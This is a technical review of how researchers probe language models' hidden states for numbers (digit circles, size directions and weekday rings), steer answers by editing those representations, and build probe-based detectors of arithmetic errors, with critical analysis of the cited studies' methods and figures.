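For the structured steps, Sun and colleagues used addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They replaced the original numbers with random ones from 100 to 999 and had Gemma write each step as an equation. They trained new probes at the equals signs on 548 steps and tested them on 137. The circular probe levelled off at about 85%, compared with 92% for the logistic and MLP probes.

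The gap is about ten test steps. If the two scores came from independent samples, the margin of error on their difference would be about 7.5 percentage points, slightly more than the gap. But all the probes were tested on the same steps, so counting the steps where only one of the two probes was right would give a more precise comparison.

Part of the difference may come from how Sun and colleagues trained the circular probe. Two numbers from this range can add up to 1,998, and a running total can go higher, so the digits may fill some of the gap between 9 and 2 on the circle. In plain additions, that gap kept the smooth L1 loss from causing trouble. Training the same probe with a loss that measures error around the circle would show how much of the difference remains.

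The free-form test was harder because Sun and colleagues had trained the probes only on 900 plain additions with numbers of three to five digits. They then asked Gemma to solve word problems step by step in its own words, and applied the probes just before the first digit of each result. The logistic probe correctly read the digit that Gemma was about to write in 87% of cases, and the circular probe in 66%. For the digit of the correct answer, the MLP probe scored 69%, the logistic probe 64% and the circular probe 49%.

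The logistic probe's success shows that the digit was still readable, so the circular probe must have missed information outside its plane or misread the angle within it. One possible cause is that the change from plain additions to prose moved the ring's centre. Such a shift can also affect a logistic probe, but that probe can use directions in which the digits are farther apart. If the circular probe matched the logistic probe after being recentred on the new hidden states, its plane still captured the digit.

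An offset could also explain the linear probe's 3% accuracy, which is well below the 11% expected from guessing among nine digits. A change in the average hidden state adds the same amount to all of the linear probe's readings and can push them outside the range of digits. The other three probes always return a valid digit, so they have some chance of being right.

### Linear probes for size

Linear probes do much better when the target is a number's approximate size. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used ridge regression to predict the base-2 logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits. They gave addition questions to two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, and probed both the numbers in the question and the model's answer. R-squared and the correlation with the true logarithm were high from the first layer onward.

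In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the readings mostly followed the number of digits, so numbers of the same length got similar values. By layer 10 the readings were close to the true logarithms, and in late layers they became noisier again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate.

The readings were much less precise than the correlations suggest. At every layer, fewer than half were within 1% of the true number. The correlations can still be high because the logarithms span about 30 units. If they are evenly spread over that range, a probe with an R-squared of 0.999 still has a typical error of about 0.27 units, or roughly 20% of the number itself. That is accurate enough to distinguish thousands from millions, but the leading digit is often wrong.

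Zhu and colleagues also trained an MLP with 256 hidden units to predict the logarithm. It had no clear advantage over a linear probe, and they concluded that models encode numbers linearly, or nearly so. Kadlčík and colleagues disagree, because their sinusoidal probe read exact numbers from embeddings more accurately than linear regression on either the value or its logarithm.

The two results are compatible if models represent size along a line and the exact value with waves. The MLP's result doesn't rule out the waves, because using them would barely have reduced its training error. An error of one in the last digit of a ten-digit number changes the logarithm by less than a billionth.

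The size direction also affects the output. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the hidden states of Mistral 7B along it in layers 14 to 19, the answers to four-digit additions became larger in 73% of cases, far more often than in their control. They counted any larger answer as a success, so this doesn't show that the direction sets an exact value.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) extended this work to numbers in different notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². A single linear probe on Mistral 7B read both notations with a median error of 2.3% in artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. A probe trained on only one notation did much worse on the other, with an R-squared of 0.56 or 0.34 depending on the training notation, so the probe has to be trained on both to find the direction they share.

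A probe with an error of a few percent can't reliably compare similar numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues used the probe's readings of two numbers to decide which was larger, accuracy fell to chance for numbers less than about 15% apart. A logistic probe on the last token of the question did better because it could read the result of the comparison directly. Its accuracy was 93.5% to 98.9% across seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models themselves answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly.

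Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on these comparisons. Adding the logistic probe's loss to the training objective raised the models' average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%. As they point out, they did not change the hidden states while a model was answering, so the probes alone don't show how the model uses this information.

### Choosing and comparing probes

The best probe depends on what a researcher wants to read and how much data is available.

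| Target | Suitable probe | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size over a wide range | Linear probe on the logarithm | Too imprecise for exact digits |
| Which of two numbers is larger | Logistic probe with two classes | Gives no values for the numbers |
| A digit, weekday or month, with many examples of each | Logistic probe | Can't read values missing from training |
| A cyclic value with few examples, or a plane for interventions | Circular probe | Ignores information outside the plane |
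| An exact number among hundreds | Several circular probes or a sinusoidal probe | Needs the right periods |
| A value that logistic probes can't read | MLP | May memorize or learn shortcuts |

A fair comparison uses the same hidden states and the same training and test sets for every probe. It also tunes the penalty and layer separately for each type of probe, and equally thoroughly. Sun and colleagues took the ridge penalty of 0.1 for their linear probe from Zhu and colleagues, who had studied other models, so this value may have been a poor choice for Gemma.

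Either all the probes should have bias terms or none should. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the linear probe and the MLP had them, but the circular and logistic probes did not. The score should also suit all the probes. Exact accuracy puts a linear probe at a disadvantage, while R-squared on the value would penalize a circular probe for reading 9 instead of 0, even though the two are adjacent on the circle. Whichever of these scores is used, the mean circular error should be reported with it.

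An MLP needs additional checks because it is so flexible. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies whether probes can find a model's answer in its early layers. It subtracts the MLP's score on a control task from its score on the real one and accepts a result only if the difference is large enough. This check exposed six cases in which the MLP had apparently relied on a shortcut in the labels.

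An experiment that compares hidden states with a baseline must run the MLP on both. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), which studies models that combine images and text, replaced its logistic probe with an MLP on both the hidden states and a simple list of the words in each caption. The MLP did worse than the logistic probe on the word lists, so a more flexible probe does not always perform better.

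These checks still wouldn't show why a circular probe does worse than a logistic one, because the two differ in several ways. Probes with only some of the circular probe's constraints could separate the causes. A logistic probe whose weight vectors lie in one plane but can point at any angle would show how much the equal spacing reduces performance. Allowing three, four or more dimensions would then show how much of the information about the digit lies outside the plane. Repeating the comparison with 50, 100 and 500 training examples would test whether having fewer weights helps the circular probe when data is scarce.

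## Tests that change the angle and observe the answer

An accurate probe or a clear ring shows that a hidden state contains a value, but not that the network uses it to get its answer. An intervention can test this. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, moves the hidden state's point in the probe plane to a new angle at one layer, and runs the later layers on the result. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the point moves from the angle for Monday to the angle for Thursday. If the model takes the starting day from this plane, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday. If it changes to something else, the edit may only have damaged the hidden state.

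### Replacing the starting day

Engels and colleagues ran this test on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with their 49 weekday prompts and 144 month prompts. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday prompts and 125 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143.

The two models made different mistakes on weekdays. Of Mistral 7B's 18 wrong answers, 13 were one day too early, and it got every seven-day question wrong. Of Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong answers, 18 were Tuesday or Thursday. The interventions used all the prompts, including those the models answered incorrectly.

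The edit takes place at the token for the starting day. It sets the point in the probe plane to the ideal position for a new day t and replaces everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts:

x′ = x̄ + VᵀP⁺(circle(t) − PVx̄)

Here, x̄ is the average hidden state, V contains the first five principal directions, and P is the circular probe fitted to those five components. The pseudoinverse P⁺ turns a change in the two coordinates into a change in the five components, and Vᵀ turns that into a change in the full hidden state.

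The paper's equation subtracts x̄ where this one subtracts PVx̄. The printed version can't be right, because x̄ has thousands of entries and circle(t) has only two. Engels and colleagues presumably meant the average's coordinates in the plane, because the probe then reads exactly circle(t) from x′.

Because the formula does not use the original hidden state, every prompt with Thursday as its new day gets the same vector at this token, whatever its original day was. The edit also removes any information about the duration from this token, but the model can still get it from the duration's own token, earlier in the prompt.

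Engels and colleagues combined each prompt with every other possible starting day or month, which gave 294 weekday runs and 1,584 month runs. They measured the average logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token, and the difference here is the original correct answer's logit minus the new answer's. A negative value means the new answer scores higher.

For comparison, they also tried three other edits:

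- replacing the whole hidden state with the one from a prompt that has the new starting day
- replacing only the first five principal components in this way and leaving the rest unchanged
- replacing the whole hidden state with the average

In the early layers, editing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state, especially for weekdays. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt, so later edits at the weekday's own token come too late.

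Editing the circle usually worked better than replacing all five components, even though the probe plane lies within those five. This is probably because the five-component edit keeps the rest of the hidden state, which may still encode Monday, whereas the circle edit replaces the rest with its average. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the other three components are irrelevant. Testing that would require both edits to replace the rest with its average.

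### What averaging out the rest does to the result

Averaging alone can't make the new answer more probable overall. If the whole hidden state is the average and the model has no other source for the starting day, its scores depend only on the duration. Each pair of days is then counted once in each direction, and the two logit differences cancel. In Mistral 7B, the circle edit gave an average logit difference of −2.58 at layer 8. A difference of that size makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the old one.

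However, this average doesn't show how often the model gave the new answer. Because the edited hidden state depends only on the new day, averaging over all original days compares the new answer with the mean of the other six. The result could be −2.58 even if a neighbouring day often scored highest. Reporting the share of runs in which the new answer scored highest would be useful.

The angle can still steer the answer when the rest of the hidden state is held at its average, so the plane is sufficient, but this experiment doesn't measure how much the model relies on the plane in an ordinary run. In an earlier version of their paper, Engels and colleagues explain that the model also uses other subspaces and that the effect is weaker if they are left alone. To measure the model's reliance on the plane, researchers would have to remove only the plane and keep everything else, as Nanda and colleagues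 did with the frequencies in their modular addition network.

The experiment also doesn't show how the model adds the days, because it changes an input to the addition, which the later layers could use in many ways. This matters especially for months, because *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that a Llama model appears to add them as ordinary numbers.

Engels and colleagues found a ring for the answer at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral 7B, but only after subtracting everything that a regression could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. They did not intervene on this second ring or find a small group of neurons that carries out the angle-addition formulas.

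### Points away from the circle

The formula also works for points that no weekday normally occupies. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues tried 100 angles with radii from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for durations of two, three, four and five days. They recorded which weekday got the highest score at each point.

If only the angle matters, the map should consist of seven wedges that meet at the centre. Each extra day of duration should change every wedge to the next weekday. Engels and colleagues concluded from their maps that Mistral 7B represents the starting day by the angle.

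This is good evidence that both coordinates matter, but it doesn't show that later layers calculate an angle. A network could produce the same wedges from seven weighted sums of the two coordinates, one for each weekday, as a logistic probe does.

### A fitted plane and an autoencoder's plane

Engels and colleagues got the plane in these experiments from a probe trained on the weekday prompts. They also tested the plane they had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B using a sparse autoencoder, without weekday labels. Hidden states from the weekday prompts form a ring in this plane too, and a circular probe fitted within it gives the position of each day.

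They then used both layer 8 planes for interventions at other layers. Neighbouring layers usually have similar representations, so a plane that the model uses at layer 8 should also work at nearby layers. The table shows the average logit differences.

| Plane | Used at layer 8 | Used at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to weekday prompts at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |
| Found by the autoencoder at layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |

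The fitted plane works better at its own layer than the autoencoder's plane does, but it has no effect two layers earlier, where the autoencoder's plane still works. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature.

One possible explanation is that the fitted probe relies on details of layer 8, since it can use any difference among the five components that helps it separate the days. The autoencoder learned from over a billion tokens of text, and a probe within its plane has less freedom to fit such details. The comparison covers one task in one model, but it shows that a probe can find a plane that works for interventions without finding the one that persists through the network.

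### Turning a digit by half a circle

Levy and Geva edited digits instead of weekdays. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally answers with 375. At layer 3, they flipped the sign of both coordinates of the point for one digit. Changing (c, s) to (−c, −s) is a half turn, or five steps on a circle of ten, so a digit v should become v + 5 modulo 10. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325.

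They tested all numbers from 0 to 999 and edited each digit in turn. An exact success required the edited digit to move by five and the other digits to stay the same. A result was close if it was within about one step of the intended number, where a step is 10 for the tens digit. (Their definition excludes an error of exactly one step, but their example includes it, and the score for the units digit makes sense only if such errors count.) The last column shows how often a random number from 0 to 999 would be close.

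| Edited digit | Exact | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

A random number would be exactly right only 0.1% of the time, so the edits have a specific effect. The result for the units digit is the most convincing, because half the answers differed from the intended number by at most one. For the hundreds digit, an answer can be up to 100 away and still count as close, even if the other two digits are wrong.

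Levy and Geva also edited hidden states along the size direction that Zhu and colleagues had found, adjusting the edit to aim for a specific number. The model gave exactly that number less than 1% of the time. This shows that the circles allow more precise edits, but not that the model ignores size, because an edit that came within 2% of the intended number would still usually fail the test.

### The scaling factor of 19

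Levy and Geva replaced the hidden state's components in the plane with components of the opposite sign and 19 times the size. This subtracts 20 times the original components from the hidden state, whereas simply reversing the point would subtract twice those components.

They reasoned that the model might represent numbers in several ways, and that enlarging the edited component would give it more influence. They chose a factor of 19 because it was the largest they found at which the model still answered with a number. They did not choose it to maximize the success rate, but they don't report how often the edit works without this scaling.

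If the model used only the angle, the scaling would make no difference. Levy and Geva thought it was necessary, which suggests that other parts of the hidden state compete with the edited digit. They used the scaling factor to try to outweigh this competing information, whereas Engels and colleagues removed it by averaging in the weekday experiment. Neither result shows how strong the plane's influence is in an unedited run.

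The other periods in number representations could be one source of competition. Adding 5 to a number switches it between odd and even but doesn't change its remainder after division by 5. The edit turns the circle with period 10 but doesn't change the component with period 2, so one now represents an odd number and the other an even one.

We can estimate the effect by adding cosines for periods 2, 5 and 10, as in the scoring method for combining circles. With equal weights and no scaling, the intended digit v + 5 scores 1, while v + 4 and v + 6 each score 2.12. The intended digit wins only if the period-10 circle has about seven times the weight of each of the others. This could explain why Levy and Geva needed a large factor. If Llama 3 8B gives the period-10 circle relatively little weight, it could also explain why 35% of the edits to the units digit missed by exactly one. Reversing the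 odd-even component at the same time would test this idea.

A large factor also shrinks the other components of the hidden state, because Llama 3 8B rescales each hidden state before a layer processes it. If the plane accounted for 1% of the hidden state's squared length, the edit would reduce everything else to less than half its usual size. This damage may explain some of the failures, and the successes come from hidden states unlike any the model normally produces.

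Another problem is that the best directions for reading a value may not be the best for changing it. A probe's weights can include directions that only cancel out noise, so moving the hidden state along those weights changes the noise directions as well as the digit. Levy and Geva fitted their probes to the full hidden state, so their weights could include more of these directions than those of Engels and colleagues, who used five components.

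Levy and Geva conclude that the digit circles affect the output, but note that there may be secondary representations or that some information may leave the number's token before layer 3. The model also only has to add zero in this experiment, which therefore tests whether it uses the circles to reproduce a number. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses them for harder sums.

### Steering along a curve

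The experiments described so far move a point directly to its new position. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studies the positions in between. It compares a straight line from one answer to another with a curve that follows the model's natural hidden states. Changing a model's behaviour by moving its hidden states is called steering.

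The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and edited the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 28 of 32, where the model has already computed its answer. The following steps produced the curve.

1. They reduced the hidden states to 64 principal components.
2. They averaged the states of all prompts with the same correct answer, such as Wednesday.
3. They drew a smooth curve through these averages. For weekdays and months the curve is a closed loop, and atan2 of the first two components gives each answer's position on it.

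The test used 50 points along each route and averaged the model's output at each point over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability moved from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it often jumped to a distant day, skipping the days in between. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day.

These jumps suggest that the late layers use more than the angle in one plane. On a perfect circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, but its angle still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, and 29% of the line is closest in angle to one of those two days. A model that used only this angle would name both days as the hidden state moved along the line. The real loop also bends through other dimensions, and the straight line departs from it in those dimensions as well.

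Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs were from natural ones. They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities, then calculated the distance from each steered output p to the nearest point q on that curve:

distance = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The table gives the sum of these distances over the 50 points of a route, averaged over pairs of answers.

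| Task | Prompts | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 84 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 48 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 909 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, outputs along the line are 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along the curve. For weekdays, though, both distances are small, about 0.007 per point along the curve and 0.019 along the line. The measure also ignores the order of the outputs. A model that jumped straight from a normal Monday output to a normal Thursday output would score almost perfectly, so the plots of the changing probabilities are better evidence of an orderly transition than these sums.

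Steering along the curve changes only the 64 components and keeps the rest of each prompt's hidden state, while the straight-line method replaces the entire hidden state with a mixture of two averages. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from losing the information outside the 64 components, rather than from the path itself. Steering along a straight line within those components would be a fairer comparison.

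Wurgaft and colleagues ran a second experiment in reverse. They chose a sequence of natural outputs, such as those leading from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the natural curve. For weekdays, the states it found matched the curve with an R-squared of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.32. The search could use only the first 32 principal components of natural hidden states, which may have made the curve easier to find.

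*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a numerical quantity, a distribution's mean, which ranged from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve kept them closer to it.

Hidden states can also carry information that the angle on a single ring doesn't capture. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Wurgaft and colleagues asked about additions of 1 to 20 days and grouped the prompts by the number added. Each group formed its own ring, and together the rings made a shape like a curved cylinder. In the first three groups, moving the hidden state around a ring still took the model's answers through the weekdays in order, but the answers were less certain when the number added was larger. A circular probe would read the same day at the same angle on each ring and miss the change in certainty.

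Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments act directly on the model's output, not on an intermediate step of a calculation. By layer 28, an edit to the last token can change which day the model names without affecting how it worked out the day. Their results therefore support using curves to control an answer, but the weekday and digit edits in earlier layers are more relevant tests of whether a model calculates with its circles.

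## Detecting arithmetic errors with pairs of circular probes

A probe can be useful even if the network doesn't compute with the plane the probe reads. Sun and colleagues used pairs of probes to predict whether a model was about to get an addition wrong. At the equals sign, one probe predicts the digit the model will write next and the other predicts the correct digit. If the two predictions differ, the detector reports an error.

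Take 458 + 341, which is 799. Since 58 and 41 add up to 99, a model could easily carry a 1 by mistake and start its answer with 8. Suppose the first probe's angle is 285 degrees, or 7.9 steps, and the second probe's is 256 degrees, or 7.1 steps. These round to 8 and 7, so the detector reports an error.

### The correct digit behind a wrong answer

The method works only if the hidden state still contains the correct digit when the model is about to write a different one. Gemma 2 2B answered about half of the 800 plain additions wrongly, yet the circular, logistic and MLP probes all read the correct hundreds digit with more than 90% accuracy in late layers. A probe that detected only the digit the model was about to write would be right only about half the time. Sun and colleagues don't give a separate score for the wrong answers, but even if all the probe's errors were in those cases, a probe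 with 90% accuracy overall would still read the correct digit in about 80% of them.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation, based on sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. They propose that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 458 + 341, Φ is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0, but a small overestimate of Φ would make the carry 1.

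Wen and colleagues fitted this model to the errors and estimated noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the carry would be wrong 42% of the time at a potential of 0.99, 2% of the time at 0.90 and almost never at 0.50. At the digit position they analysed, 93% of the errors were off by exactly one. A hidden state that produces a wrong digit therefore tends to lie near the border between that digit and the correct one. A probe trained on correct answers can place this border slightly differently from the network's output step.

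### Whether the probe does the sum itself

A probe might also get the correct digit by finding the two numbers in the hidden state and adding them. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to read the inputs at layer 5. These probes read each of the six digits with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct answer was readable only in much later layers. If probes could add the two numbers, the answer should have been readable at layer 5 too.

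This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. The hundreds digit depends only on the size of the total, so even a logistic probe could in principle find it by adding the two numbers in one weighted sum, if the hidden state encoded both precisely along straight lines. The failure at layer 5 shows that the hidden state there does not encode them that way.

The test doesn't rule out that a probe completes the addition itself. A late hidden state might contain the sum of the two hundreds digits and a rough estimate of the carry, and a probe could learn to combine them. Sun and colleagues similarly think that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result. The MLP also had only 560 training examples, which may be too few to learn addition with carries even from perfect inputs. Training the same MLP on the six input digits would show whether it can learn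 the task.

Studies of other tasks disagree about how often a model that answers wrongly still represents the correct answer internally. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on cases where the model chose the wrong candidate in a task that did not involve arithmetic. The probe still found the correct value 74% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, had to recall two numbers and add them. When they answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually still recoverable, but the sum apparently had not formed. That study looked for the sum among the highest-ranked tokens, so it could have missed a sum stored in another form.

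### Five detectors

Sun and colleagues compared five detectors. The table gives each detector's number of trainable parameters for Gemma 2 2B and its accuracy on free-form word problems, the hardest test.

| Detector | How it decides | Weights and biases | Free-form text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate circular | Compares two circular readings | 9,216 | 61% |
| Joint circular | Uses the difference between two angles trained together | 9,216 | 69% |
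| Separate logistic | Compares two logistic readings | 46,080 | 68% |
| Separate MLP | Compares two MLP readings | 2,370,580 | 70% |
| Single MLP | Classifies the answer as right or wrong directly | 1,181,186 | 72% |

The three separate detectors can raise a false alarm whenever either probe misreads a digit. If each probe were right 92% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be right only 85% of the time, so about 15% of correct answers would cause a false alarm. In practice, the two probes probably misread many of the same prompts, which would lower the false alarm rate.

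Rounding also discards information. Circular readings of 3.4 and 3.6 round to different digits although the angles are only seven degrees apart. A detector could instead report an error when the two angles differ by more than some threshold. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

The joint circular detector does use the angles directly. Its printed formula for the probability that the answer is correct is

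ŷ = sigmoid(θ₁ − θ₂), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This formula doesn't measure whether two digit readings agree. If the angles are equal, the result is 0.5, which favors neither a correct answer nor an error. If they are one digit apart, the difference is ±0.63 radians, and the result is 0.65 or 0.35 depending on the sign. An error in one direction would therefore be rated more likely to be correct than a right answer.

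Training can still make the formula work by moving θ₁ above θ₂ for right answers and below it for wrong ones. But then neither angle has to represent a digit, and the detector is just a classifier with four weight vectors. The joint detector's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model's answer and the correct answer lie on two circles.

The formula sigmoid(b + k cos(θ₁ − θ₂)) compares two digits using their angles, θ₁ and θ₂. Its output is highest when the angles match and falls equally in either direction as they move apart. With k = 50 and b = −47.55, it gives 0.92 for equal angles and less than 0.001 for angles one digit apart.

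### From plain sums to word problems

On plain additions, most of the detectors exceeded 90% accuracy in late layers, and the best reached about 95%. Guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues got similar results with a mixture of additions and subtractions, with longer numbers and with Phi-3. On structured steps from GSM8K word problems, all five detectors stayed near chance until about layer 15 and then levelled off between 80% and 90%.

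The way Sun and colleagues chose those steps could have made detection easier. If all the equations in a response were right, they used the first one. Otherwise, they used the first wrong one. Right examples therefore always came from the start of a response, while wrong ones could come later. A detector trained on these steps could partly rely on how much text came before the equation.

The transfer test avoids that problem because its detectors were trained only on plain additions. Those prompts all had the same format, so the detectors could not have learned the link between position and correctness. They still reached about 85% on the structured steps, which is the best evidence that the signal concerns the arithmetic.

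In free-form text, accuracy fell to between 61% and 72%, even at each detector's best layer. The separate circular detector did worst, in line with the low accuracy of circular probes on this text. The joint detector was eight points more accurate with the same number of weights, perhaps because its angles don't have to represent digits.

Sun and colleagues compared the detectors with a majority-class baseline, but not with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. This is a serious omission because Kadlčík and colleagues found that wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities, and reading a probability requires no probe. For an equation with both numbers written out, a calculator takes even less computation and is always right. A probe would be most useful in free-form text, where the numbers are hard to extract, but these detectors were least accurate there.

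### False alarms when errors are rare

The balanced test sets also don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise when errors are rare. Gemma 2 2B got only 3,329 of 319,972 additions wrong, or 1.04%. If a detector caught 95% of errors and passed 95% of correct answers, then in 10,000 additions at that error rate it would catch about 99 of the 104 errors but also flag about 495 of the 9,896 correct answers. Only about 17% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

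For an error rate e, the share of alarms that are right is

0.95e / (0.95e + 0.05(1 − e)).

The next table applies this formula to Gemma and to the error rates that Kadlčík and colleagues measured on additions of numbers below 500.

| Model | Wrong answers | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 84% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 4% |
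| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 1% |

The same detector becomes less useful as models improve. For half the alarms on Gemma's sums to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1%. Word problems are somewhat more favourable because Gemma makes more mistakes on them. About 5.9% of its correctly formatted steps were wrong, so if a detector correctly classified 85% of right steps and 85% of wrong ones, 26% of its alarms would be right.

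### Asking the model to redo a step

Sun and colleagues also tested whether flagging a suspected error can help a model correct itself. When the detector flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma recalculate the step. They used the single MLP detector at layer 25, trained on plain additions, so the experiment does not show whether circular probes would help.

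Of 685 steps, the detector correctly flagged 178 as wrong and mistakenly flagged 22 that were right. If half the steps were wrong, roughly matching the dataset's balance, the detector missed nearly half the errors. The best two messages corrected 21 of the flagged errors (11.8%). More forceful wording did worse. Telling the model that the step was "definitely wrong" corrected 16 errors and made one of the 22 right answers wrong.

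The other messages left all 22 right answers unchanged, but this sample is too small to show that asking again is safe, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 13%. In the example with 10,000 sums, correcting 11.8% of the 99 detected errors would fix about 12 answers. If asking again also spoiled more than 2.4% of the 495 right answers flagged by mistake, it would add more errors than it fixed.

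Wen and colleagues adapted the method to sums of three long numbers and found that it lowered accuracy in all three models they tested. They compared it with a simpler correction that replaces the model's digit with an MLP's prediction of the correct digit. The table shows the share of correct digits.

| Model | No correction | Asking again | Using the MLP's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% | 79.9% | 89.1% |
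| Gemma 3 4B | 72.9% | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% | 88.1% | 95.5% |

In Qwen3-8B, asking again corrected 8% of the wrong digits but spoiled 6% of the right ones. Because far more digits were right to begin with, it introduced more errors than it fixed. The result for Qwen3-4B is less reliable, because the reported rates of corrected and spoiled digits are both close to zero and can't explain a drop of six points. The test also differs from the original, since Wen and colleagues interrupted the model partway through a number to have it redo a single digit, while Sun and colleagues had it redo a whole equation.

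Using the MLP's digit gave better results, which suggests that the correct digit was often readable but the model could not use a warning. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) describe a related separation between computing a sum and checking it. They think this separation explains why smaller models struggle to notice simple arithmetic errors.

### Longer sums, other operations and open-ended reasoning

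A detector that checks only the first digit suits Gemma's three-digit sums, where all but one of the 3,329 wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit. Longer sums can go wrong at any column. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that errors at difficult carries in some models, particularly Gemma 3 27B, seem to occur independently and at random. A detector for such models would have to check every digit, and each check would add another chance of a false alarm.

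Reading correctness directly was also harder in longer sums. Logistic probes in Qwen3-4B read the correct digit with 95% accuracy and the model's digit with 99%, but classified answers as right or wrong with only 82% accuracy. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear boundary between right and wrong answers, since both occur close to the border between two digits. They balanced the data separately for each target, so these scores don't show how accurate a pair of digit probes would be.

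Štefánik and colleagues used sinusoidal probes to look for the correct result in Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states when it got other operations wrong. A probe on at least one layer found the correct result in 57% of wrong subtractions, 26% of wrong multiplications and 94% of wrong divisions. These figures overstate what a detector could achieve, because it would need a way to pick the right layer in advance. In a separate experiment on three models, moving hidden states towards the correct result fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors, but the researchers had to supply that result.

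Detectors for open-ended reasoning classify a whole solution as right or wrong instead of probing for digits. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong solution than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reached 0.95 on held-out mathematics problems with a 3B Qwen model, but only 0.74 with the 7B version. Having the models retry every problem lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Retrying only the problems they were known to have gotten wrong raised it by only one point.

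The benefit of hidden states also depends on what else the detector can use. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a detector that already used information from the model's output. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions but by less than 0.005 on a task where the output-based detector was already nearly perfect.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) found a similarly small advantage on hard mathematics problems. Its probe scored 0.81 on both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, while a classifier that used only features of the written text scored 0.78 and 0.77. In the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of failures in which a single step had made a correct answer practically unreachable. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule based only on solution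 length.
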